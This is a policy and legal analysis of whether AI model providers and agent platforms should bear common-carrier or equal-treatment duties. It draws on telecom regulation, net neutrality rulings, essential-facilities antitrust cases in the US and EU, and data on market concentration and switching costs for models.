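Studies disagree about whether access rules reduce investment. *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries* (Grajek and Röller, 2012) followed more than 70 telephone operators in 20 countries over ten years. After allowing for the possibility that regulators act differently where companies invest more, it found that stronger access rules reduced investment by individual companies and by the industry as a whole. *Stimulating Investment and the Telecommunications Act of 1996* (Willig, Lehr and colleagues, 2002) found that established American companies invested more in states where competitors paid less to lease their networks, which is consistent with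 competition pushing them to improve. However, other differences between the states may explain that result. The study was also submitted to the FCC by AT&T, which was then a major leaser of those networks.

Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2015) used detailed local data to study broadband across Britain in *Unbundling the Incumbent*. Making BT, the established company, lease its wires to rivals raised the number of households with broadband only in the early years. Leasing kept improving quality after that, because rivals installed their own equipment on the wires and offered faster service than BT. Cable companies, which had their own networks and no duty to share them, raised both quality and take-up. From 2006, Britain also made BT run its network as a separate division, which gave the people handling rivals' orders less reason to delay them. On this evidence, leasing works best where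 rivals add something of their own to what they lease, and it does not replace a second network.

The investment problem is serious for AI. Yoo points out that under a leasing rule, a competitor can wait to see which investments pay off and ask to share only those, while the owner bears the losses on the rest. A company that trained four expensive models and succeeded with one would be asked to share that one. However, much depends on the price of access. The 1996 Act made telephone companies lease parts of their networks that they had never sold separately, at prices set by regulators. Model providers already sell access at prices they choose, so a rule against favouring their own agents would burden them less than leasing burdened the telephone companies.

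Yoo lists five conditions under which common carriage works: a uniform product, simple interfaces, stable technology, a finished network and steady demand. Water, gas and electricity meet them. So did the telephone call, which needed little more than a delay of under 300 milliseconds. Frontier AI models clearly fail the conditions on stable technology and a finished network. But the conditions predict trouble for price controls better than they predict trouble for equal treatment. When the United States capped prices for basic cable television, for example, bills fell, but studies that adjusted for the number and quality of channels found that customers were paying more for what they got. A model provider under a price cap could similarly save money by serving a model that is cheaper to run.

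### How internet providers gained and lost the duties

Net neutrality is the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or favour lawful traffic according to where it comes from. It covers much of the same ground as a duty to serve and a nondiscrimination rule. For most of the years after 1996, the FCC classed internet access as an information service, outside Title II, but the classification later began to change with the party in the White House.

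| FCC order | Class of service | Main rules | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Information | No blocking, no unreasonable discrimination | D.C. Circuit struck down both rules in 2014 |
| 2015 | Telecommunications | No blocking, slowing or paid priority | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2016 |
| 2017 | Information | Disclosure of practices | D.C. Circuit upheld most of it in 2019 |
| 2024 | Telecommunications | Similar to 2015 | Sixth Circuit struck it down in 2025 |

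The FCC's 2014 defeat is the most relevant to AI. The court accepted that the FCC had some authority over broadband, but ruled that an equal treatment rule of this kind amounts to common carriage, which the FCC may not apply to an information service. So the FCC reclassified broadband in 2015, then used only six provisions of Title II and waived the rest, including advance approval of prices.

The D.C. Circuit upheld both the 2015 order and its reversal because of *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in June 2024. The Sixth Circuit therefore looked for the best reading of the 1996 Act and decided that broadband is an information service.

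The court's argument depended on the word "capability". An information service offers a capability for, among other things, "retrieving" information, so the provider does not have to store or process anything itself. The court found it enough that a broadband provider lets customers stream films from Netflix's servers. The FCC replied that by this logic a telephone line is an information service too, since a caller retrieves information from a friend. The judges answered that information here means something already recorded, like the data on a computer, whereas a telephone company transmits what people say as they say it.

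That answer works for telephone calls but does not save the whole argument. A 1990s telephone line also let a customer dial in to an internet provider and retrieve stored files, and nobody thought this made telephone service an information service. The court replied that a telephone company offers basic transmission on its own, while an internet provider sells transmission and access together. Justice Antonin Scalia had rejected a similar point in a 2005 case about cable internet, writing that a pizzeria that brings pizza to your house does offer delivery. The court's historical argument was stronger, because the FCC had treated internet access as an information service for nearly two decades after the 1996 Act.

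The full Sixth Circuit refused to rehear the case in March 2025, according to Law360's *In re: MCP No. 185*. That August, the groups defending the order said in Free Press' *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review of FCC Open Internet Rules* (2025) that they would not seek Supreme Court review. One of their lawyers expects a later case to reach the Supreme Court because two other appeals courts have taken a different view. The law firm Perkins Coie notes that the ruling changed little for customers, since the 2024 order had never taken effect.

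### State laws and the position of AI

The outcome of the broadband dispute matters little for AI, because both the FCC and its opponents agreed that firms offering machine learning or cloud computing provide information services. The FCC therefore can't make a model provider a common carrier under Title II, and the 2014 ruling would stop it from imposing the same duties under another name. An agency that tried anyway would probably also face the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic importance. The Sixth Circuit judges who suspended the 2024 order thought broadband likely raised a major question.

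The FCC's lack of power leaves room for state rules. When the FCC repealed its own rules in 2017, it also tried to bar states from passing theirs. California copied the 2015 rules into state law in 2018 anyway, and the D.C. Circuit threw out the ban in 2019. According to Jones Day's *Ninth Circuit Approves California's Net Neutrality Law, Shifts Focus to FCC* (2022), the FCC gave up the power to displace state rules when it placed broadband outside its own authority. The Ninth Circuit followed the same reasoning when it let California's law stand (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022). Washington, Oregon and Vermont also have net neutrality laws, and New York requires affordable service for poorer households, according to Public Knowledge's *After the Sixth Circuit, What's Next for Broadband Oversight?*. Farrar (2025), chief counsel of California's Public Advocates Office, reads the Sixth Circuit's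 decision as giving states "a clear path" to regulate broadband.

The federal government has since found a way around this that needs no authority over broadband. A construction program offers states money if they stop enforcing net neutrality rules and rules that affect prices. California, the last state to accept, took $1.4 billion in November 2026 to connect 270,000 people, but disputed the conditions (Johnson, *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*, 2026). It still wants to enforce its rules, including the one requiring a telephone company to serve anyone in its territory (Neenan, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*, 2026). Two days later, the federal agency running the program had not changed its position (Neenan, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*, 2026). If the agency prevails, the state's rules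 could be unenforceable for 14 years (Dayen, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*, 2026).

State AI laws face both kinds of pressure. A December 2025 executive order told the FCC to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws, and told the Commerce Department to deny part of the same broadband money to states whose AI laws it considers onerous. The reasoning that saved California's net neutrality law is a strong argument against an FCC override, because an agency that cannot regulate AI models should not be able to stop states from regulating them. That argument does not help a state that has signed a grant agreement.

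A national duty would need a new statute. Ramzanali asked Congress to consider one that would stop model providers from discriminating unreasonably in price, speed or quality between similarly situated customers. Brookings would also require nondiscriminatory terms for computing power and distribution, with exceptions for safety and national security. It advises regulating how owners behave instead of defining the technology. The broadband cases support that advice, because judges were still arguing in 2025 about what "capability" had meant in 1996. But a law about conduct still has to say whose conduct it covers. Connecticut needed two words to add the telephone, but AI has no equally obvious term. A statute that named "model providers" might miss the phone makers and marketplaces that can also shut an agent out.

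## When does competition law force a firm to share its facilities?

Competition law rarely forces a firm to share its facilities, and less often in the United States than in the European Union. A private carrier may normally choose its customers, a right the US Supreme Court recognised in the *Colgate* case of 1919. The exceptions come from the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 bans agreements between firms that restrain trade. Section 2 bans monopolization, which is having monopoly power and getting or keeping it by improper means. Courts have sometimes counted a refusal to serve a competitor as improper, especially when the competitor needed an essential facility, which is an input that a dominant firm holds and rivals cannot reasonably duplicate.

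### Four cases in which courts ordered access

In 1889 the financier Jay Gould and a group of railroads set up a company to control how trains got into St. Louis. It bought the main bridge over the Mississippi, the station and the connecting tracks, and later took over a second bridge and a ferry that carried rail cars. Twenty-four lines met at St. Louis and none passed through, so any railroad that wanted to cross the river there had to use the company's property. Fourteen railroads came to own it, and another could join only if every owner agreed.

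In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the U.S. Supreme Court found a violation even though the owners let other railroads use the tracks at the same charges they paid themselves, partly because outsiders had no enforceable right to equal treatment. The government wanted a breakup, but the Court ordered the owners to admit any railroad to joint ownership on equal terms and to serve any that preferred to pay for use. A breakup remained the fallback if the owners failed to produce an acceptable plan. The Court also stressed that the river and hills made St. Louis unusual. In an ordinary city, railroads could build terminals for their own exclusive use, because a railroad they shut out could build another.

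In 1945 the U.S. Supreme Court applied the Act to a much weaker bottleneck. The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative that gathers news, had more than 1,200 member newspapers, and its by-laws barred them from selling news to nonmembers. A newspaper could join easily unless it competed with a member. In that case it needed the member's consent, or else a majority vote and a payment of 10 percent of everything AP had collected from its local competitors since 1900. Newspapers could buy from other agencies, and some managed without AP. The Court still ruled against the by-laws, because competitors had combined to handicap their rivals. It approved an order that AP supply members' competitors without discrimination, but denied that this made newspapers a public utility.

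Both cases involved competitors acting together, which the Sherman Act treats more harshly than one firm acting alone. Model providers that agreed to shut out a kind of agent would face that harsher treatment.

Otter Tail Power sold electricity in 465 of the 510 towns in its part of Minnesota and the Dakotas, under franchises that lasted ten to twenty years. When Elbow Lake and Hankinson voted to run their own local systems, Otter Tail, acting alone, refused to sell them power wholesale or to "wheel" power, meaning to carry it over its lines from other suppliers willing to sell. In *United States v. Otter Tail Power Co* (1971), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota banned both refusals but let the company charge rates that covered its costs, subject to approval by the Federal Power Commission.

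The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that part of the order in 1973 by four votes to three. Congress had considered making electric utilities common carriers in 1935 but dropped the idea. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, thought the Court was imposing a duty that Congress had declined to impose. The majority reasoned that Congress had left the matter to voluntary dealing, which antitrust law governs. Congress has never made model providers common carriers either, so under the majority's reasoning they are fully subject to antitrust law.

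The fourth case concerned ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and involved no bottleneck in the usual sense. One company owned three of the four mountains, and a rival, Highlands, owned the fourth. For years they sold a joint ticket for all four and split the money according to where people skied. Then the larger company demanded that Highlands accept a low fixed share, and ended the joint ticket when Highlands would not. It also refused to sell its own lift tickets to Highlands for use in a package, even at full retail price. Highlands' share of Aspen's skiing fell from 20.5 percent to 11 percent in four years.

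A jury awarded Highlands $2.5 million, which the Sherman Act triples, and a 1981 injunction required the companies to offer a joint four-area, six-day ticket. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Aspen Skiing Co. v. Aspen Highlands Skiing Corp* (1985) upheld the verdict without deciding whether the mountains were an essential facility. The justices relied on the larger company's conduct, because it had turned away customers who would have paid full price and the jury could conclude that it did so only to hurt Highlands.

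### The four-part test

Lower courts meanwhile turned the older cases into a rule. MCI was a new long-distance company with its own microwave towers, but it needed Bell's local wires to reach its customers. AT&T refused some of the connections. The Seventh Circuit's *MCI Communications Corp. v. AT&T Co* (1983) listed what a competitor has to prove:

1. A monopolist controls the essential facility.
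2. The competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
3. The monopolist has denied the competitor the use of it.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met all four conditions. Nobody could afford to lay a second set of wires to every home, and AT&T offered no legitimate business or technical reason for refusing access. Its internal documents described "buying time" through "delaying tactics". Once a competitor has proved its case, the test requires access on nondiscriminatory terms, but it gives no method for setting a price.

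### Why American courts pulled back

In a 1989 article, the Harvard law professor Phillip Areeda called the essential facility an "epithet" that needed limiting principles. He complained that the cases gave no consistent reason for forcing a firm to share what it had built. He would order sharing only where it was likely to lower prices or increase output or innovation, and would always accept a legitimate business reason for refusing. He also argued that courts should not use antitrust law to impose a duty they cannot supervise, such as one that would require a judge to manage prices and terms day by day.

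The Supreme Court adopted much of this in *Verizon Communications Inc. v. Law Offices of Curtis V. Trinko, LLP* (2004). Verizon had fallen behind on filling orders from rivals that leased parts of its New York network under the 1996 Act, and state and federal regulators penalised it. A law firm that bought its telephone service from one of those rivals then sued under the Sherman Act. The Court rejected the claim. Justice Scalia's opinion placed *Aspen* "at or near the outer boundary" of liability and listed how Verizon's case differed. Verizon had never dealt with these rivals voluntarily, had not refused to sell at its own retail price, and did not sell the leased parts to the public at all. The opinion added that regulators were already watching Verizon, and that judges who handle such technical disputes may punish legitimate competition by mistake.

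*Trinko* neither accepted nor rejected the essential facilities doctrine. The justices said that "some lower courts" had crafted it, and that it could not help a plaintiff that already had access under another law.

In *Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009), AT&T's rivals accused it of a margin squeeze in broadband. A margin squeeze occurs when a firm charges competitors a high price for an input and sells its own finished product at a low price, so that competitors cannot cover their costs. The Supreme Court held that the two prices together did not violate antitrust law if each was lawful on its own. AT&T could charge what it liked for its broadband lines because antitrust law did not oblige it to sell them, and its retail price was lawful unless it was below AT&T's own cost.

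The hypothetical model provider in the previous section, which charged every agent $10 a trip and undercut its rivals at $8, would win on this reasoning. It has no antitrust duty to sell access, and $8 is well above its own cost. European courts reached the opposite conclusion in *Deutsche Telekom* (2010) and *TeliaSonera* (2011). They treat a margin squeeze by a dominant firm as an abuse in its own right if it would drive out an equally efficient competitor.

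Lower U.S. courts have since read *Aspen* narrowly. In 2013 the Tenth Circuit ruled for Microsoft, which had shared Windows interfaces with the maker of WordPerfect and then withdrawn them. The court required proof that the withdrawal made no business sense except as a way to hurt a rival. Microsoft expected to earn more by selling its own word processor, so the claim failed. A model provider that drops a competing agent could usually argue that it expected to earn more from its own agent. In 2021 a federal judge ruled that Facebook's general policy of refusing API access to competing apps was lawful.

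Competition law can also limit the conditions a firm attaches to dealing. A U.S. Department of Justice report notes that such conditions raise "very different competitive concerns" from a flat refusal. A provider that sold its model only to developers who promised not to use another would therefore face closer scrutiny than one that refused to sell at all. Courts can also order sharing as a remedy for a different violation. In 2025 a judge who had found that Google used exclusive deals to protect its search monopoly ordered it to share some search data with competitors.

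### The case for bringing the doctrine back

Many scholars think the Court went too far. The lawyer Shulman, in *Refusals to Deal*, asks whether *Trinko* and *linkLine* left any limits on refusals. *Deconstructing Trinko* (2024) objects to the deference *Trinko* gives monopolists, which the opinion justifies on the theory that the pursuit of monopoly profit drives innovation. It also points out that the Court disparaged the theory that a firm may not use power in one market to gain an advantage in another, which it had endorsed a decade earlier. The usual complaint against a model provider that sells agents is that it uses its power this way. In 2020 the staff of a U.S. House subcommittee recommended that Congress revive the essential facilities doctrine and override the decisions that had weakened it.

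These critics' best argument about AI comes from *Trinko*. The justices saw little benefit in antitrust enforcement because two regulators were already policing Verizon. No regulator polices access to AI models, so enforcement could do much more good there. The argument is sound on this point, but the justices also gave reasons that do not depend on a regulator, and lower courts have relied mostly on those.

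Revivalists also answer Areeda's point about supervision. A court need not set a price for a model that the provider already sells to thousands of customers, because it can order the provider to sell to the rival on the same terms. That is easier than pricing a telephone exchange, and the AP order worked in much the same way. This remedy works less well when the provider can comply on paper and serve the rival badly. Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expect exclusion in AI to happen this way, without an open refusal or a change in price. The four-part test covers denial of use, so a rival with a slow connection would struggle to meet its third condition. Besanson and Celani would ask whether the provider's conduct materially raises rivals' costs or lowers their quality, and would not require proof that the model is indispensable.

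It is harder to answer the worry, familiar from telephone leasing, that forced sharing discourages investment. Ordering the provider to sell at its published price reduces that worry, but the provider could then raise the price for all its customers without affecting its own agent.

### The European line

Article 102 of the EU's main treaty bans the abuse of a dominant position. The Court of Justice has applied it to refusals to supply since the 1970s and set out strict conditions for doing so in the 1990s. In *Magill* (1995), broadcasters in Britain and Ireland each published a guide to their own programmes and would not license the listings to a publisher who wanted to print them all in one magazine. Nobody else had the listings, viewers wanted the magazine, and the broadcasters had no good reason to refuse. The Court upheld an order to supply the listings.

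In *Bronner* (1998), the small Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* wanted to join the only nationwide home delivery service, which belonged to a much larger publisher. The Court said that a refusal is abusive only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable. The delivery service was not indispensable because *Der Standard* could use the post, shops and kiosks. Showing that its circulation was too small to afford its own delivery service was also not enough. It would have had to show that a second service would be unprofitable even for a newspaper as large as its rival.

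The Reuters reporter Foo recounts that the European Commission fined Microsoft €497 million in 2004, partly for withholding data from rivals. The data would have let other firms' servers work properly with Windows computers. The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2007, even though rivals were still selling servers. It reasoned that the Commission did not have to wait until competition had almost disappeared.

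The *Android Auto* case loosened the conditions much further. Android Auto puts a driver's phone apps on the car's screen, and outside developers can adapt their apps to it with templates from Google. In 2018 the energy company Enel launched an app for finding and reserving charging stations and asked Google to make it compatible. Google refused, at first citing the lack of a template for such apps and later citing security and limited resources. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million. The authority had tried to satisfy *Bronner* by arguing that drivers had no safe or convenient alternative, according to *Android Auto (C-233/23)*, a set of slides by Castillo de la Torre (2025), a director in the Commission's legal service.

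Under the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), a dominant firm may have to open its platform to a third party's app even if access is not indispensable. This applies if the firm built the platform with a view to letting third parties use it, and access would make the app more attractive to consumers. A refusal can harm competition even if the app and its competitors keep growing without access. But the firm may refuse if no template exists for that type of app and making one would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or is technically impossible. Otherwise it must build the template within a reasonable time, and may charge appropriately for it.

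Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) emphasises that the judgment may require a dominant platform to create an interface that does not yet exist. Arnold & Porter's *The CJEU's Preliminary Ruling on Art. 102 TFEU in Alphabet and Google* (2025) calls the judgment "Not a Straight Win" for the Italian authority, and the Court did leave an Italian court to apply the new rule to Google. The ruling still removes the condition that *Der Standard* failed to meet.

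### Two refusals

Suppose a start-up with a booking agent asks a model provider for an account. The provider, which sells its own booking agent and has 45 percent of the market, refuses. Two rival providers have 30 and 20 percent, and their models book trips about as well.

A second start-up makes a booking agent for phones. All its customers use the same operating system, which runs 70 percent of the country's phones. The operating system's owner allows the app into its store but lets only its own assistant operate other apps.

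| What the start-up must prove | Refused by the model provider | Refused by the phone system's owner |
|---|---|---|
| US: monopoly power | Fails | Probably succeeds |
| US: cannot duplicate the facility | Fails, since two other firms sell models | Succeeds |
| US: denial of use | Succeeds | Disputed, since the app is in the store |
| US: feasible to provide | Succeeds | Disputed on security |
| US: conduct like that in *Aspen* | Partly succeeds | Fails |
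| EU: dominant position | Probably fails | Succeeds |
| EU: platform built for third parties, or indispensable | Succeeds | Disputed |
| EU: no security or technical justification | Probably succeeds | Disputed |

The first claim fails in both Europe and the United States because the start-up can go to another provider. In Europe, that is the claim's only weakness. If the provider were dominant, the start-up could argue that the API exists for outside developers, and would not have to show that it cannot manage without the API. In the United States, even a provider with 80 percent of the market might win. The start-up could argue, as Highlands did, that the provider had refused to sell at its own retail price. But the start-up had never been a customer, and the provider could reply that it expects to earn more from its own agent. A start-up that the provider had served for two years and then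 cut off would have a stronger case.

The phone company's refusal does more damage, yet the American claim probably fails too. The start-up could meet the four-part test if the judge accepted that partial access amounts to denial. *Trinko* would still be an obstacle, because the owner has never let any outside agent operate other apps. It therefore hasn't ended an earlier course of dealing or turned down a retail price. An owner that opened this function and later closed it would be at greater legal risk than one that never opened it, which is a reason not to open it. The system's 70 percent share also matters. If it ran only half the country's phones, the start-up could not overcome that weakness by arguing that all its own customers use the system. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit rejected Epic Games' attempt to treat Apple's system as a market of its own.

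The European claim depends on how the court defines the platform. If the platform is the operating system, *Android Auto* applies, because the owner built the system for outside apps. The owner will say that the platform is only the function that operates other apps, which it built solely for its own assistant. *Bronner* would then apply, and the start-up would lose if its agent could make bookings on websites instead. The start-up has the better argument, because Google had no template for electric-car charging apps either, and the Court still looked at Android Auto as a whole.

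The remaining justification is security, which is a reasonable concern because an agent that can operate other apps could read a customer's messages or move money. But the owner's own assistant has the same powers. To refuse lawfully on this ground, the owner would have to show that an outside agent adds a danger that vetting and permission prompts cannot control.

### One case at a time or a standing duty

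A common carrier duty would cover the model provider that competition law doesn't, because it applies whatever the firm's market share and the customer doesn't have to show harm to competition. That makes it more useful to the first start-up but more intrusive, since small providers that threaten nobody would also have to serve their rivals.

MCI's dispute with AT&T allows a direct comparison of how quickly antitrust law and carrier regulation work, because MCI used both at once. A court ordered AT&T to connect MCI on the last day of 1973, and an appeals court reversed the order on April 15, 1974. The next day AT&T told its local companies to cut off MCI's customers on 24 hours' notice. On April 23 the FCC, enforcing AT&T's duties as a carrier, ordered the connections, and AT&T restored them within ten days. MCI had filed its antitrust suit that March. A jury decided the case in 1980, and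 in 1983 an appeals court sent the $1.8 billion judgment back for a new trial on damages. Regulators can also be slow, however. MCI asked the FCC in 1963 for permission to build its first route and waited six years for it.

Europe can act faster through interim measures, which apply while an investigation continues. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to reopen WhatsApp to competing AI assistants, about eight months after Meta announced it would exclude them, according to Steptoe (2026). The Commission has rarely used this power, and in 2001 a court suspended the Commission's order against the data company IMS Health within months.

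Antitrust remedies have been hard to supervise. The government sued the St. Louis railroads in 1905, according to Leagle, and the case was back before the Supreme Court in 1924. In between, the Court had to explain its decision and modify the order. After the EU told Microsoft to share its server data, the two sides argued for years about the price, and in 2008 the Commission fined the company a further €899 million for charging too much. Otter Tail was still asking the judge for permission to bring a lawsuit in 1978 (*United States v. Otter Tail Power Co*, D. Minn. 1978). But that judge never had to set the price of electricity, because the Federal Power Commission did it. A judge who ordered a model provider to serve a rival would have no such agency, and would have to rely on the provider's published prices or work out a fair one in court.

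## Is any layer of agent infrastructure controlled by too few firms?

Two firms, Apple and Google, control the operating systems of nearly all phones, which is too few for anyone trying to sell an AI agent. It is less clear whether too few firms control models. Three firms collect almost everything that businesses pay for model access, but they often overtake one another, and anyone can download a slightly older model for free. Cloud computing is the least concentrated of the three layers, though leaving a provider can be expensive.

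Competition law seldom restrains a firm without a large market share, but a customer can depend on a single supplier even in a market with several, and market shares don't measure that dependence.

### Models

The best-known figures come from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. The firm estimated that by September 2026 Anthropic was taking 55 percent of business spending on model APIs, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier the figures were 40, 27 and 21 percent, so the three firms' combined share rose from 88 to 95 percent. The estimates draw on a survey of about 400 American decision-makers.

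a16z's *Leaders gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, gave OpenAI about 56 percent of spending in late 2025. That survey covered 100 chief information officers at very large companies, according to eMarketer's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*. Timing cannot explain the whole gap, because Menlo already had Anthropic ahead in 2025. The choice of customers probably explains more, since OpenAI had signed up many of the largest companies first.

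Ramp economist Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that 44.8 percent of the corporate card company's customers paid Anthropic in October 2026 and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI. These are not market shares, since a firm can pay both. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says that Ramp's data cover more than 70,000 American companies but lean towards technology firms and miss many large ones. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026) ranks the firms differently, with 68 percent of organizations using Google and 41 percent using OpenAI, but it counts anyone who uses Google's cloud, whether or not they use its models.

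The usual measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. Ten equal firms score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On Menlo's market shares, model access scores about 4,070, up from about 2,770 a year earlier. If a16z's figure is right, OpenAI's 56 percent share alone adds more than 3,100. The surveys differ on which firm leads, but the market is highly concentrated on either one.

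Entry at the frontier is expensive. Menlo estimates that firms are spending $102.5 billion a year on developing models, according to the Chinese news report *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026). One recent entrant, Elon Musk's AI company SpaceXAI, has grown quickly. The share of Ramp's customers who pay it rose by 2.2 points in October to 6.3 percent. But Kharazian notes that SpaceXAI has an immense advantage in computing power, which few other newcomers could match.

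The lead has changed hands, but within a group of about four firms, all of which also sell agents. Menlo Ventures (2025) found that OpenAI had half the business market at the end of 2023 and a quarter of business usage by mid-2025. Among Ramp's customers, Anthropic passed OpenAI in May 2026.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market in which one firm can supply the total output more cheaply than two or more firms could, however they split it. Competition in such a market wastes money and tends to end in mergers or bankruptcies, so waiting for new rivals does not fix the concentration.

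In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), law professors Sitaraman and Narechania argued that AI has features of a public utility, including high capital costs, economies of scale and network effects. Narechania had already argued that machine learning is a natural monopoly. A provider pays a large cost once to train a model and little for each answer, so its average cost falls as it gains customers. Those customers also supply data that improves the model, which attracts more customers, a pattern called a network effect.

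In October 2026, Sitaraman listed functional monopoly as another ground for regulation. A firm can have one without a large market share if it is the only real choice at the point of sale or for some set of users, or if switching would be too costly for its customers.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that high fixed costs matter less in a larger market. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each request costs one cent. If customers make 100 billion requests, one provider can serve them for $2 billion, while two would need $3 billion, or 50 percent more. If customers make 5 trillion requests, one provider needs $51 billion and two need $52 billion, or 2 percent more. Both markets are natural monopolies under the formula, but a competitor adds only trivial waste in the second.

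They compare a speculated $1 billion cost to train GPT-5 with more than $13 billion in expected OpenAI revenue for 2025. Menlo's totals for 2026 are less favourable to their case, since the $102.5 billion that firms spend on development equals 58 percent of the $176.8 billion that businesses spend on deploying AI. Much of the $102.5 billion pays for research and for competing models, so no single entrant would need all of it, but fixed costs have not become trivial.

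Goldstein and Salib's better argument is that firms can follow slightly behind the leaders for much less money. Each improvement in a model takes a multiple of the computing used for the last one, so a firm that stops a little short of the frontier saves most of the cost. Better training methods also halve the cost of reaching a given ability about every eight months. OpenAI spent more than $100 million training GPT-4. Less than two years after its release, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a better model for just over $5 million, not counting earlier research. Goldstein and Salib ask readers to imagine railroads if the cost of laying track halved every eight months.

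Goldstein and Salib also doubt the network effect. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and is rewarded for success. This depends more on well-designed practice problems than on user data. The argument works well for mathematics and coding, but less well for agents. A provider whose agent books a million trips learns which bookings failed and why, which a newcomer would have to learn some other way. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again as training moves to a wider range of tasks.

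Prices seem to support them. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For example, Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on an exam of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

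The same firm made both models, so the fall in cost alone does not show that competitors caused it. The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks the falling cost makes free models less of a threat to the leaders, whose own models keep getting cheaper to run. Customers also don't buy a fixed level of ability. Four top models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 69.5 percent of the AI spending that Ramp tracked in October, slightly more than in September. The price trend does rule out the pattern of the captive railroad town, where a monopolist could charge a high price for the same service year after year.

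Goldstein and Salib conclude that the government should, for now, do nothing about market power in models, even if it exists. They argue that temporary profits reward the leaders for building the next model, and that followers soon compete those profits away. They particularly oppose regulators setting prices or quality, because experts disagree about what will work next. That objection applies much less to an equal treatment rule, which lets the provider set its own prices and design.

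Their essay also deliberately leaves out vertical integration, where one firm owns several layers, though most complaints about agent infrastructure arise from it. An independent coal mine served by three railroads could still have run short of rail cars if all three railroads had owned mines. One railroad might have supplied the cars anyway to win the mine's freight, and a model provider might likewise serve a competitor's agent to win its business. Competition makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

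### Open-weight models as a check

The maker of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so others can run it on their own computers or rent it from any company that hosts it. The maker cannot cut off a customer who already has the file. Goldstein and Salib estimate that the best open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier.

Menlo found that open models handled 19 percent of American companies' usage in 2026, up from 11 percent, but took only 4 percent of spending. Price explains almost all of the difference. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens, the small chunks of text that models process, against $0.70 for closed ones, so 19 percent of the tokens should account for about 4 percent of the money. Spending therefore greatly understates how much companies use open models, and a closed provider that raises prices on routine tasks will lose customers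 to them.

A six-month gap can matter a lot for agents, because errors compound. If a booking takes 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes about 82 percent of bookings, while one that gets each step right 97 percent of the time completes about 54 percent. A company might accept the second model for sorting email but be unable to sell a booking agent built on it.

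The check also depends on a few Chinese firms. They received 89 percent of what American companies spent on open models. Moonshot AI's Kimi alone received 61 percent, compared with 7 percent for Meta's Llama. On OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to hundreds of models, Chinese models had handled more tokens than American ones for 27 consecutive weeks as of November 1, according to 吕 (2026), in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国*. These firms cannot withdraw the models they have published, but they could stop publishing new ones, and governments could restrict the models' use. Without new releases, the existing models would within a year or so be too far behind to hold down anyone's prices.

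### How a customer gets locked in

Changing models can take just an afternoon if a program only sends and receives text. An agent is harder to move, because its maker has fitted it to how one model follows instructions, when that model uses tools and which mistakes it tends to make. Suppose the small company with the booking agent pays provider A $100,000 a month, and provider B offers an equally good model for $80,000. The switching costs below are invented.

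| Cost of moving from A to B | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two engineers spend six weeks rewriting instructions and tool connections | $60,000 |
| Tuning B's model on the company's past bookings | $40,000 |
| Running B alongside A for a month to compare results | $80,000 |
| 2,000 extra failed bookings in the first weeks, at $30 each | $60,000 |
| Total | $240,000 |

Moving from provider A to provider B costs the company $240,000 and saves $20,000 a month, so it takes a year to pay for itself. If the company expects to change models again in six months, moving makes sense only if B is at least $40,000 a month cheaper. A new company with no agent yet would face similar building costs with either provider, so it can choose the cheaper one. The existing company therefore benefits less from competition between the providers.

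The rapid pace of new models shortens the time in which a move can pay off, but it also means that A will retire its old model, and the company will have to redo some of this work even if it stays. If adapting to A's next model costs $100,000, going to B instead costs only $140,000 more, and the move pays off in seven months. Each retirement therefore gives competitors a chance to win customers. A cut-off like Windsurf's is worse for the customer, who has to pay for the move at a time the provider chooses.

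A duty of equal treatment would help customers who are locked in. Without one, A could offer discounts to newcomers while raising prices for customers who can't easily leave. If A had to charge both groups the same, competition for new customers would hold down the price for everyone. Large customers can negotiate for themselves, but Kharazian reports that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, and the booking company is unlikely to be one of them.

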